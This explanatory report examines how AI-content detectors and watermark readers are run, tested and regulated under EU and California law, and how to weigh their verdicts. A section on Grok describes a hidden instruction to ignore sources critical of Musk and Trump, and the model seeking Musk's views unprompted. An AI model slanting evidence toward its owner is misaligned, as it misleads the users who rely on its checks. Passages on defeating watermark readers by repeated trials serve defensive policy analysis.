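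A company that does offer a check still decides what it covers. OpenAI marks images from its API, except those from models it plans to retire soon, including gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5. It makes sense not to spend engineering time on models that are about to disappear, but their unmarked pictures will outlast them, and a correct "no signal found" result won't help anyone identify those pictures as AI-generated.

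The choice of threshold is less visible. Rijo reports that OpenAI's text detector, when set to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts, finds the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words). The table estimates results for the same passages at stricter settings, assuming that scores for marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves with the same spread.

| Unmarked texts wrongly flagged | Marked texts caught | Marked texts missed |
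|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 53% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29% | 71% |

A maker would choose one of the lower rows whether it wanted to protect innocent writers or customers who pass off AI text as their own, so users can't infer the motive from the setting. They still need to know the setting, though. A school told only that the detector "rarely makes mistakes" could be reassured by a clean result at the bottom row's setting, where the detector would miss most marked texts.

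Companies also choose which error rates to publish. To its credit, OpenAI has released some unflattering ones, including the 17% after rewording and the low detection rates in languages such as Romanian. But when it reported that its method matched or beat the alternatives it had tried, including SynthID for text, it gave no figures for the comparison, according to Rijo. Detector vendors soften bad results by pointing to upcoming improvements. When Thompson showed companies how their tools had done in the New York Times test, several replied that they were about to release major updates. This may well have been true, but a company could say the same after any test.

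Outside testing is the main protection against all of this, and it depends on access. Reuters could measure the effect of cropping on Meta's tool because anyone could upload a picture. Testing OpenAI's text detector requires the company's approval. OpenAI names its first research partners as John Thickstun of Cornell, Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich and the Kempelen Institute in Slovakia. Vechev is a credible critic, since he helped show in 2024 how outsiders could forge and remove text watermarks. Even so, OpenAI could stop giving outside researchers access.

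The testers have interests too. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as Thompson's article discloses, and NewsGuard sells data about false claims to technology companies. Their results are still useful because they published enough about their methods for others to challenge them.

### OpenAI and the detection of text

OpenAI has twice kept a text checker from the public. The first case is weak evidence of a conflict of interest, though people often cite both. OpenAI released a text classifier in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The tool was wrong so often that leaving it online would have harmed more people than removing it.

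Low accuracy is a less convincing reason in late 2026 for OpenAI not to have replaced its classifier. Commercial detectors now do far better on long, undisguised text, and recent chat models can match them. OpenAI could presumably build a good classifier if it wanted to, although even a good one would lead to many false accusations if hundreds of millions of people could use it.

The second case is harder to judge. In August 2024 Deepa Seetharaman and Matt Barnum reported in the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had had a text watermark ready for about a year while its staff argued over whether to release it. According to internal documents, the method was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. In an April 2023 company survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival did not, and 69% expected detection to lead to false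 accusations. OpenAI also commissioned a separate survey, in which people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one.

OpenAI gave other reasons in public. It described the watermark as accurate and fairly resistant to light rewording, but easy to defeat by translating the text or having another model rewrite it. It also worried about non-native English speakers, a concern that BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* mentions alongside circumvention. These writers may use ChatGPT mainly to put their own ideas into good English, and a teacher might treat the watermarked text as cheating.

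Both sets of reasons are plausible, and a company can hold both. OpenAI's October 2026 test results support the technical reasons. Its current method, textGrain, detects about 95% of marked 400-token passages on psychology and substantially fewer on mathematics. Both rates are below the older figure of 99.9%, though that figure may refer to a different method or to longer texts. Determined cheats could also evade a mark that mostly disappears after moderate editing, so it would mainly catch careless users.

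Despite those weaknesses, OpenAI introduced the mark where the law requires one. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, dated 5 October 2026, announced watermarks for text in the EU while describing watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. Rijo quotes the company as saying that it did not make the mark a global default because a regional start gives it "room to learn". Elsewhere, the mark is off by default, and only programmers who use the API can turn it on.

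Teachers can't get access to OpenAI's text detector to check homework, even though ChatGPT text handed in by a pupil in France may carry a watermark. Text from a pupil in the United States who uses the ordinary app has no watermark at all. Anthropic, by contrast, lets approved educational bodies use its checker. Scott Aaronson, who worked on text watermarking at OpenAI, told Byrne (2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*) that he was "gratified" that the EU law had passed but "disappointed" by the lack of effective tools for the public.

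The 2023 survey helps explain this pattern. It asked users what they would do if ChatGPT added a mark and a rival did not, and some said they would use ChatGPT less. In the EU the rival has to add one too, so OpenAI loses less by complying. Elsewhere the commercial risk remains. But a company that was simply cautious about an immature technology would also start in the one place where it had no choice, so the regional launch alone doesn't show that OpenAI's motive is commercial. The evidence for that would be stronger if detection became much more reliable and OpenAI still left the mark off everywhere else.

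### What independent vendors gain from alarm

A vendor that sells a detector but makes no generator is tempted to exaggerate the detector's accuracy. Its customers buy because they fear being fooled, and most of them can't tell a good detector from a bad one, so an exaggerated claim may win more business than an honest one.

Workado is the clearest case of overclaiming. The company advertised its text detector as more than 98% accurate across all types of AI text, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content, National Law Review reports. Chris Mufarrige, consumer protection director at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), described the product as "no better than a coin toss" when the regulator announced a proposed settlement in April 2025.

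The FTC alleged that Workado trained or adapted its model to work well only on academic writing, while telling customers it had used a wide range of material such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries. A vendor in that position might have had a respectable test result that would mislead customers who didn't know it came from academic writing.

The commissioners voted 3–0 to approve the final order, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates to 28 August 2025. Workado may now make claims about a detector's effectiveness only if it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. According to the FTC, Workado must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance after one year and then annually for the next three years.

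However, Workado was known under its former name, Content at Scale AI, for software that wrote blog posts, so it was not purely a detection company. The case is evidence that people who sell detectors may exaggerate, whatever else they sell, but it doesn't show that independence makes exaggeration worse.

Image detectors also advertise figures that may not hold for the pictures people most want to check. Blachez and colleagues tested five companies' detectors for NewsGuard and recorded the companies' claims. ScamAI advertised a general detection accuracy of 95.3% on its website and warned that accuracy varies by media type. On 15 authentic war photographs and 15 heavily altered versions, its detector was right 21 times out of 30, or 70%. At 95.3% accuracy, it should have made one or two mistakes, but it made nine. AI or Not advertised 98.9%, based on its own evaluation of a public academic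 collection, and its detector was right 29 times out of 30. Its claim may be fair, at least for pictures like these. A buyer who saw only the two websites would have had little reason to expect such a large difference.

A vendor that benefits from alarm about AI-generated text won't necessarily flag more human writing by mistake. Vendors can lose customers over false accusations, and concern about them was part of why Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's detector in August 2023. On scientific abstracts, Pangram made almost no false flags but missed many AI-generated texts, which fits an effort to avoid false accusations better than a wish to raise alarm. Vendors are more likely to exaggerate in their advertising, where customers have a harder time noticing mistakes.

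### Grok and the instruction about its owner

An operator's interests can also affect accuracy checks, and a single sentence in the checker's instructions may be enough. In February 2025, users of Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found this line in its hidden instructions: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." People were already asking Grok to check political claims on X, which Musk also owned. An assistant that followed this line would still search the web and cite real pages, but it would leave out sources that say Musk or his political ally Trump spread misinformation.

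Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had recently come from OpenAI and had changed the instructions without asking anyone. He said that the employee thought the change would help, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. He added that the company deliberately made its instructions public, and that the system had worked as it should.

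The explanation may be true. Users found the line because Grok would show them its instructions, and the company quickly corrected it. But the explanation also means one employee could change what a widely used fact-checker counted as evidence without anyone at the company reviewing the change first. The change affected people who asked Grok about Musk that weekend in much the same way whether or not the owner had ordered it.

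A later episode shows that an assistant can favour its owner without being instructed to. In July 2025 Simon Willison found that Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a disputed subject, although the instructions he could see didn't ask for this. xAI said the model had no opinion of its own and identified xAI as its maker, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI then changed the instructions to prevent this. For claims about an assistant's owner, another company's assistant is a better starting point, and the original sources are better still.

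### Why a company's tool misses its own output

A company's checker can fail to recognise the company's own content without any cover-up, though people often suspect one. The checker may have had no access to the signal that identifies the content, or the signal may have been lost before the file reached it. The company may also have had little motive to look for the signal, but this is the hardest of these explanations to demonstrate.

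| Explanation | Result on an original file | Result on a damaged copy | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the signal | Missed | Missed | Another tool finds the mark in the same file |
| Lost signal | Found | Missed more often as the damage increases | Other tools that read the mark fail too |
| Weak motive | Depends on what the company chose to build | Depends on what the company chose to build | The company could have read the mark and decided not to, or it raised the threshold to avoid awkward results |

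A lost signal would explain Meta's results with cropped pictures well, because the tool had recognised every one of them before they were cropped. In a New York Times test in early 2026, Thompson reports, ChatGPT could not identify a fake picture that it had created moments earlier. The most likely explanation is lack of access. OpenAI had been attaching Content Credentials to its images since 2024, so the original file probably carried a readable record, but OpenAI told NewsGuard around the time of the test that ChatGPT could not determine whether content was AI-generated.

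When an assistant can't check content because it lacks access to the right tool, that explains the individual failure but not why the company hadn't provided the tool. Software for reading Content Credentials is free, and OpenAI could have connected it to ChatGPT long before 2026. Google had a working SynthID reader in 2023 but didn't let Gemini users run one until more than two years later. The companies may have had little incentive to act sooner, but they may also have had a lot of other work or worried that people would misread the results.

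Other cases stay unsettled because only the company has the evidence. When Gemini contradicted itself about the White House picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, The Intercept gave Google the files and asked it to check its logs, but never got an explanation.

A blind test could separate some of these explanations. The tester would collect pictures from several companies' generators, made from the same prompts, mix them with real photographs and remove anything that identified the source. Each company's checker would then judge all of them. Comparing a checker's miss rates on its own company's pictures and on a rival's is a start, but one company's pictures may simply be harder to recognise. The comparison therefore needs a second checker, as in this invented example:

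| | Company A's pictures missed | Company B's pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's checker | 30% | 20% |
| Company B's checker | 20% | 20% |

Both sets are equally hard for company B's checker, so the extra 10 points in the first row come from the pairing of company A's checker with its own pictures. An investigator would need several hundred pictures from each company to be reasonably sure that a gap of this size wasn't chance. Even then, the gap would not prove intent, since related models can share blind spots and favour familiar output without any motive on the company's part. Showing intent would require records of how the company set the threshold or why it left out a check. The Wall Street Journal's account of OpenAI's user survey is the closest to such a record so far.

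Nobody appears to have published a full test of this kind for the companies' image or video checkers, but some partial comparisons exist. OpenAI reported in 2024 that an experimental classifier recognised about 98% of images from its own DALL·E 3 and flagged only 5% to 10% of images from other companies' models. The gap is the reverse of what a company hiding its own output would produce, but it is no evidence of good faith, because OpenAI designed the classifier to recognise DALL·E 3. For text, Yuan and colleagues found that about as many chat models were better at recognising their own writing as were worse. This is some evidence that models don't generally tend to protect their own output, but the study tested chat models' judgements, not the checking tools that companies sell or promote.

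The census by Indicator and WITNESS came closer to testing the companies' own tools. Of the dedicated detectors it found, only one recognised every image from its own company's generator. The published summary doesn't separate original files from altered ones, so the misses could have any of the three causes. The census also ran 243 tests in total, so there can have been only about 40 for each company that had a tool.

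Social media platforms' record on labelling is similarly mixed. In Indicator's first audit of AI labels, its staff published 516 posts with AI-made pictures and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled only 169 of them, about a third. TikTok labelled videos made with its own in-app tool but no other AI videos, which would make sense if it relied on what it already knew about its own output. Google and Meta, however, regularly failed to label content from their own generators, although they were in the best position to recognise it. After a second audit, David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI transparency law, told Indicator that platforms seemed "either unwilling or unable" to coordinate their labels, but the audits can't show which.

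SynthID.com now makes a better test practical. Google runs the site, which reads the same kind of watermark in pictures from Google and OpenAI, so lack of access should no longer explain a difference in results between the two. A newsroom could make several hundred pictures with each company's generator, crop and compress them in the same way, and upload them without naming the source. If the site missed many more of Google's pictures than OpenAI's, the newsroom would next need to rule out that Google embeds a fainter mark. If it missed more of OpenAI's, OpenAI's mark could be fainter, or Google could have taken less care with a competitor's content.

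## Keeping the checker independent by law and by outside testing

The EU and California both require companies that make AI generators to offer a way to recognise their output. Under both sets of rules, the company whose content is being checked runs the check or chooses who does. Neither sets a maximum error rate or requires anyone outside the company to test the tool.

### What the EU requires

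Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies to "providers", the companies that put an AI system on the market under their own name. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires them to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that software can read, and to make the output "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, and companies may take costs into account.

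The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave systems already on the market until 2 December. Those included most of the chatbots and image generators people used that summer, according to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026). Indicator and WITNESS counted public tools in August, before that deadline, so some of the seven companies that seemed to have none may not have been breaking any EU rule. They now risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

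The practical details are in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues. About 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the law. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* warns that other companies have to justify their own methods and may get more requests for information.

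Signatories have to put both signed metadata and a hidden watermark in images, audio, video and text files such as PDFs. Text outside a file, such as a chat reply, needs only the watermark. Text under 200 tokens needs no mark, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rules. Companies have to offer a free tool to read each kind of mark they use. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who run very large numbers of checks, but not regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers or schools.

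Under the code, users must also be able to download a digitally signed result that includes a hash of the file, the time and the tool's address or name. The Intercept's reporters could have used such a record when Gemini contradicted itself about the White House picture. The company must delete the uploaded file immediately after the check. This protects a journalist's sources, but it also means that nobody can use the company's copy to settle a dispute, so it is safer for users to save the result at the time.

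The code is less strict about text because text watermarks are less reliable. Until better methods emerge, a company may let only verified experts with a legitimate need use its text watermark reader. These experts include educational organisations, so whether OpenAI can keep refusing teachers who want to check homework probably depends on whether checking homework counts as a legitimate need. Ball complained on 5 October that most people can't access the detectors the law relies on. Two days later, Google opened SynthID.com, which partly addresses the complaint for pictures but not for text.

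### What California requires

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. The original wording, in FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code* (2025), required any company whose generator had more than a million monthly users to offer a free "AI detection tool". The tool only had to recognise content from that company's own system. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) extended the Act to other businesses. According to TechInformed, duties start in January 2027 for large online platforms and in January 2028 for makers of cameras and other recording devices.

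A third law, SB 1000, rewrote the Act on 30 September 2026 and took effect at once, so many guides to the Act are already out of date. The tool is now called a "disclosure verification tool", a more accurate name for something that looks for one company's marks. SB 1000 also removed the million-user threshold, so the Act covers any generator that the public can use in California. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that companies may now send users to another firm's tool instead of building their own.

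The Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it doesn't help a Californian teacher check an essay. The attorney general and local government lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. If a court treated a missing tool as one violation per day, a year without it would cost about $1.8 million. A large company could easily afford that, but a fine of 3% of its turnover would be a serious loss.

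The text of SB 1000, published by CalMatters (2026), requires the mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as is technically feasible. The standard for the tool is much lower, since it only has to let users "assess" whether the company's system made or altered the content. Meta's tool might well meet that standard, even though it failed to verify 55% of tightly cropped pictures in the Reuters test.

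Companies must also collect feedback on how well the tool works and use it in any attempt to improve it. This feedback will expose false flags, because the owner of a genuine photograph will complain, but it will expose few misses, because a user who sees "no mark found" on a fake usually doesn't realize that anything went wrong.

The federal government could still override state laws. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives proposed a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban might not cover California's Act, which regulates what companies add to content and offer to the public. The dispute over federal powers continued in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*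 (2026) reported on the group's opposition to every such move since December 2025.

| | EU: Article 50 with the code | California: SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Images, audio, video, text | Images, audio, video |
| Who must provide the check | The generator's maker | The generator's maker |
| May another firm run it? | Yes, but the maker is still responsible | Yes, if the tool meets the Act's conditions |
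| Maximum error rate | None | None |
| Outside testing | Optional | Not mentioned |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation per day |

The EU's marking and detection rules resemble California's Act partly because the Act influenced them. The three academics who led the drafting of the EU rules credited the Act with an "instrumental role" in their work, in a statement quoted in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*.

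Neither set of duties covers a company that sells only a trained detector, or an assistant's judgment of whether a claim is true. The tools most likely to be used against a student are therefore outside both. The FTC acted against Workado only after the company had advertised its detector.

### Error rates without a limit

The EU code requires "low error rates" but gives no figure. Companies have to measure how well they detect marks in unaltered files, and then in files altered by cropping, compression, taking a screenshot or filming a screen. For text, the changes include paraphrasing and translation into another language and back. The tool has to maintain its "intended performance levels" after these changes, which seems to let each company set its own levels.

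The code's glossary also defines an error rate loosely, as the chance of misclassifying content as "AI-generated or manipulated". Read literally, that covers false flags but not misses. The glossary lets companies break the rate down further, and a sensible regulator would ask for both the false-flag rate and the miss rate. But a company could cite the definition to justify publishing only its false-flag rate if that figure were more flattering.

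Until recognised tests exist, companies use their own. They may bring in independent experts but do not have to. They must give their compliance documents to the authorities on reasoned request, and the law protects trade secrets in those documents. In comments on the second draft, WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger requirements on public reporting. The final code requires companies to report test results but does not clearly require them to publish any. According to PYMNTS, an earlier draft would have given users "confidence scores". The final version instead requires the tool to show whether its answer comes from metadata, a watermark or something else.

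There is a decent argument against a legal maximum error rate, because a limit that suited pictures would be impossible to meet for short text, and loosening it to suit text would make it far too lenient for pictures. Limiting only misses could also do harm, since a company could comply by choosing a looser threshold that flags more innocent writers.

Requiring companies to publish both rates avoids this problem, because they can still choose the threshold but everyone can see its effects. They would need to report figures for original files and for each common kind of damage separately, along with the version and threshold used. This would add little work, since signatories already have to do the tests. The main objection is that cheats could use the results to learn what works. OpenAI's own figures show that changing a quarter of the words defeats its text watermark most of the time. But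 people who sell rewriting tools would have tried that anyway, and a school that had never seen the figure might have trusted a test that found no watermark.

### Tests that the company can't prepare for

Published error rates are only as reliable as the tests that produced them. Originality.ai's miss rates looked far lower when Jabarian and Imas tuned its threshold on the same texts they used to test it. A company that has the test files in advance can also tune its detector to them, even without meaning to cheat.

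A public body could prevent this by keeping its test files secret. It would open ordinary accounts with each generator, make pictures the way a customer does, and alter copies in the ways the code lists. It would then mix them with genuine photographs and submit everything to the checker. Using ordinary accounts would also catch products that add no mark, such as the older image models that OpenAI left unmarked before retiring them. The EU's deletion rule would help keep the files secret, since it bars the company from keeping what testers upload.

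The test would have to be much larger than the ones journalists have run. With 1,000 marked pictures, the measured miss rate would normally be within about three percentage points of the true one, and the body could reuse the same 1,000 for every kind of damage. False flags are harder to measure because a good tool makes few of them. To be reasonably sure that a tool wrongly flags fewer than one picture in 10,000, the body would have to test about 30,000 unmarked pictures and get no flags.

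Those pictures would also have to be free of AI editing. The dispute over the five politicians' photographs shows how hard this is to confirm afterwards, so the body would probably have to take the pictures itself or get them straight from cameras. It would have to repeat the test whenever a company changed its threshold and, for trained detectors, also whenever an important new generator appeared. A government could afford this, but most newsrooms could not.

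The EU could create such a test under the code, which would replace companies' internal benchmarks with methods endorsed by the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both the general-purpose model and the product built on it. That probably includes ChatGPT and Gemini, so one office could test the most widely used systems without 27 countries each building their own collection.

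### Wider access to readers and keys

Opening up a watermark reader makes outside testing possible but gives forgers something to practise on.

Suppose a forger has a small alteration that removes the mark 5% of the time, and the reader reports only whether it detects the mark. Ten independent attempts would give the forger about a 40% chance of success, and 50 attempts about 92%. A limit on checks per user slows this down, although forgers can open more accounts. If the reader also shows an exact score, a forger can keep each change that lowers it and progress much faster. A public reader should therefore report only whether it detects the mark, while approved testers also get the score.

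A company may struggle to tell a careful tester from a forger, since both upload many altered copies of the same picture. SB 1000 allows "reasonable limitations on access" to prevent malicious use, and a company could apply these limitations to a critic. The EU code handles this better by guaranteeing free and unlimited checks for researchers, fact-checkers and the media.

Sharing the secret key as well would let outsiders check text without going through the company. But every copy would add to the risk of theft, and the company could not simply replace a stolen key, because everything it had already marked would still depend on the old one. For most purposes, testers don't need the key as long as the reader gives them a reliable answer.

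The case for handing over a reader is stronger when a company shuts down, because without it people could no longer check years of marked pictures. Under the EU code, a company may retire a reader only if the replacement works at least as well and can still read old marks. If it stops without a replacement, it must give the reader to the authorities. This resembles escrow, in which a third party holds a copy in case the owner fails, but the handover comes only at the end, when a bankrupt company may have no staff left to explain the software. Depositing a copy in advance would be safer for users if the authority could keep it secure.

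Even if watermarks were perfectly secure, someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could simply ask an AI tool to brighten it slightly, and the result might carry a real AI watermark. The remedy is to put more detail in the watermark. The EU code encourages companies to record what kind of edit their system made, and allows watermark readers to show which part of a picture changed, but it requires neither.

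### Outside auditors and separate companies

An auditor can examine things that a test can't, such as why a company chose its threshold or left a product out. California has begun to build an auditing system for AI in general. In September 2026 it created a state registry of auditors and a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office called the standards the first in the country. However, one of the laws, SB 813, is about "potential safety risks", according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*, and SB 1000 does not require companies to submit their verification tools to anyone.

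An auditor that the company picks and pays has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Even if every auditor is honest, the company can distort the results by choosing which report to publish. Suppose a checker misses 30% of marked pictures, and five auditors each test it on a different random sample of 200. By chance alone, the lowest miss rate among the five will typically be about 26%. If the company publishes only that report, its tool will look better than it is.

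A regulator could remove this freedom by assigning the auditor and publishing every result. It could pay the auditor from a fee charged to all generator makers, so that the auditor would not lose its next job over a harsh report, and have someone else repeat part of each audit. The drawbacks are the fee, some delay, and outsiders' access to confidential systems. There may also be few people who understand watermarking well and have never worked for one of the companies. Repeating a test on the same files takes little work and is fairly conclusive, but there is no similarly simple way to recheck an auditor's judgment about why a company acted as it did.

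Complete separation would bar companies that sell generators from running the checks. This would remove the temptation for a company like QuillBot to flag a text and then sell a way to fix it. But the rule would work poorly for watermarks, because the generator's maker has to create the mark and an outside firm would need the maker's tool to read it. It would also remove free checks from products that millions of people already use. Separate checkers would still need testing, because a company can exaggerate what its detector does whatever else it sells, as Workado showed.

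A more practical division is for the maker to add the mark and for others to read it. The Commission's guidelines lean this way. According to Orrick, they expect companies to move to publicly available, industry-standard readers, and treat reliance on a company's own reader as temporary. The guidelines are not binding, but the code sets a deadline of 2 February 2027 for making watermark readers work together. Companies can choose from several methods, which differ in how much independence they offer:

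| Method | How a check would work | Who gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shared access method | One site sends the file to each company's reader | Each generator's maker |
| Public signpost | A readable tag in the content shows which reader to use | Usually the generator's maker |
| Shared reader | A group of companies runs one reader for all members' content | The group |

The code also accepts other methods that work equally well. All of these would save a fact-checker from uploading the same picture to five sites, but only the shared reader removes the individual company's control over the verdict. SynthID.com already works somewhat like this for OpenAI, whose pictures Google checks. However, Google still checks its own pictures, and OpenAI has to depend on a competitor.

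The safeguards deal with different problems, so the choice depends on which failure seems most likely:

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Main cost or risk | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published error rates | Users can't tell what a verdict is worth | Shows cheats which changes work | Measured under the EU code, with no clear duty to publish |
| Secret tests by a public body | Companies choose easy tests or tune to them | Large collections that need regular renewal | Not required |
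| Open access to the reader | Only approved outsiders can find faults | Forgers can practise | Required for most media, restricted for text in the EU |
| A deposited copy of the reader | Marks become unreadable if a company closes | Theft | EU handover only on closure |
| Assigned outside auditors | Companies hide or shape awkward choices | Fees, delay and access to secrets | Not required for checkers |
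| Separate generator and checker | The same company gains from the verdict | Loses free, built-in checks | Allowed but not required |

Publishing both error rates should come first, because the companies that signed the EU code already have to collect the data. Secret tests would be the next most useful step, because they would show whether the published figures were true. They would also work on trained detectors and assistants, which have no watermark key to share. Neither the EU's marking rules nor California's Act requires anyone to test these tools.

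## Deciding what to do with a verdict

The chance that a verdict is right depends on the checker's error rates and on how common AI-made items are among those being checked, which has to be estimated. Whether that chance is high enough to justify acting on the verdict depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### From a flag to a probability

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 images, of which 100 are AI-made. It catches 75% of the AI-made images, a figure chosen only for illustration. It also wrongly flags 13.3% of the genuine ones, the combined rate in NewsGuard's test with war photographs. The detector would then flag 75 AI-made images and about 120 of the 900 genuine ones, so only 38% of its flags would be correct.

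Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer. It is simplest with odds:

odds after the flag = odds before × (share of AI images flagged ÷ share of genuine images flagged)

The odds before the flag are 100 to 900, or 1/9. The fraction in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.75 / 0.133, or about 5.6. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.625 after the flag, which is a probability of 0.625 / 1.625, or 38%.

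| AI-made images in 1,000 | Genuine images wrongly flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.3% | 75 | 120 | 38% |
| 100 | 1% | 75 | 9 | 89% |
| 500 | 13.3% | 375 | 67 | 85% |
| 500 | 1% | 375 | 5 | 99% |

The detector is the same in the first and third rows, but when half the images are AI-made, its flags are far more reliable and its clean results are less reliable. About 3% of the unflagged images are AI-made when there are 100 AI images in total, compared with about 22% when there are 500.

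The starting share, or base rate, is usually the hardest number to find. A newsroom can estimate it by counting how many earlier suspicious pictures turned out to be AI-generated. The share will be higher than among all pictures online, because people mostly check what already looks odd. But if a picture looked odd because of its smooth skin and blurred background, and the detector flagged it for the same reason, the editor has counted one clue twice. Without records, it helps to do the calculation with a low guess and a high one. If both lead to the same decision, the exact base rate doesn't matter.

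A second verdict multiplies the odds again only if its errors are unrelated to the first one's. Checkers with related errors should count as one piece of evidence.

### How sure is sure enough

Let p be the probability that an item is AI-made. Someone who accuses its owner has a chance of 1 − p of being wrong, and someone who does nothing has a chance p of missing a fake. Accusing has the lower expected cost when

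p > cost of a wrong accusation ÷ (cost of a wrong accusation + cost of a miss)

If a wrong accusation is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 90%. When 10% of the images are AI-made, the detector with the 1% false-flag rate falls just short, because its flags are right 89% of the time. When half are AI-made, a detector that catches 75% of them could wrongly flag up to about 8% of genuine images and still meet the threshold.

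Nobody can measure exactly how much harm a missed fake or a wrong accusation does. As a workable substitute, one can estimate how many missed fakes one would accept to avoid a single wrong accusation, and use that number as the ratio in the formula.

A newsroom has to decide at least whether to print a picture and whether to call it AI-made, and these decisions have different thresholds. If printing a fake is nine times as bad as holding back a genuine photograph, the editor should hold any picture with more than a 10% chance of being AI-made. Calling a picture AI-made in print is an accusation, and if a false accusation is nine times as bad as failing to identify a fake, the editor should be at least 90% sure before making it. The flag that is right 38% of the time is therefore enough to hold the picture but not to call it fake. Pictures with a probability between 10% and 90% belong in a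 third category, "not established", which an editor with a deadline may find hard to use.

A teacher also needs stronger evidence for some steps than for others. Even a weak flag can justify asking the pupil an open question about how the essay came about, because that does an honest pupil little harm. A zero needs much stronger evidence. The teacher also has to be clear about what the pupil is accused of, because a school that allows AI polishing must treat flags on polished essays as wrong. Imagine 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100, honest pupils had AI polish 300, and pupils wrote 600 unaided. Suppose a detector flags 75% of the AI-written essays and 1% of the unaided ones. Suppose it also flags 38% of the polished essays, as GPTZero did with polished abstracts in the test by Karr and colleagues. That makes 75 right flags and 120 wrong ones, 114 of them on polished essays, so the chance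 that a flag is right is back to 38%.

Courts already use a threshold of 50% in ordinary civil cases, where the standard is "more likely than not". This treats the two errors as equally bad. Criminal courts require much more. The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, and putting ten to one into the formula gives a threshold of about 91%. Courts don't convict by formula, but the calculation shows that a typical detector's flag is far from proof when fakes are rare.

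### Students accused after a flag

Australian Catholic University registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), a report by the Australian Broadcasting Corporation. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated" and said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, including every case in which Turnitin's AI detector was the only evidence.

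The ABC's documents and emails indicate that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. A paramedic student, whose essay the detector had labelled 84% AI-written, asked for further evidence and received the same essay without the highlighting. A nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs, and she believes this is partly why she didn't get one.

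The share of cases that the university dismissed, a quarter, is not the detector's error rate, because the university may have dismissed some cases against guilty students for lack of evidence, and some innocent students may have accepted a penalty. If the investigators relied on the detector's report, their findings are not an independent test of the detector either.

The university's rules were better than its practice. Australian Catholic University's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, a guide for staff, allowed the detector as an initial "flag" but not as the sole evidence for an allegation. The guide also described the tool's percentage as the share of the text that it attributes to AI "with 98 per cent confidence". The 98% can't be the chance that a student cheated, because that chance depends on how many students in the class used AI, which the software has no data on. But a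 lecturer could easily read it that way.

Integrity officers asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories to rule out AI use, a practice Broadley said had ended. Such requests put the burden of proof on the accused, a problem the University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* also raises. A full set of dated drafts is good evidence of innocence, but because many honest students don't keep drafts, not having them is weak evidence of guilt.

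ACU dropped the detector in March 2025, more than a year after learning of problems with it. The harm from a wrong accusation is hard to quantify, but it isn't trivial. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* reports on 22 students who had been investigated for misconduct. The sample is small, and students with bad experiences may have been more willing to respond.

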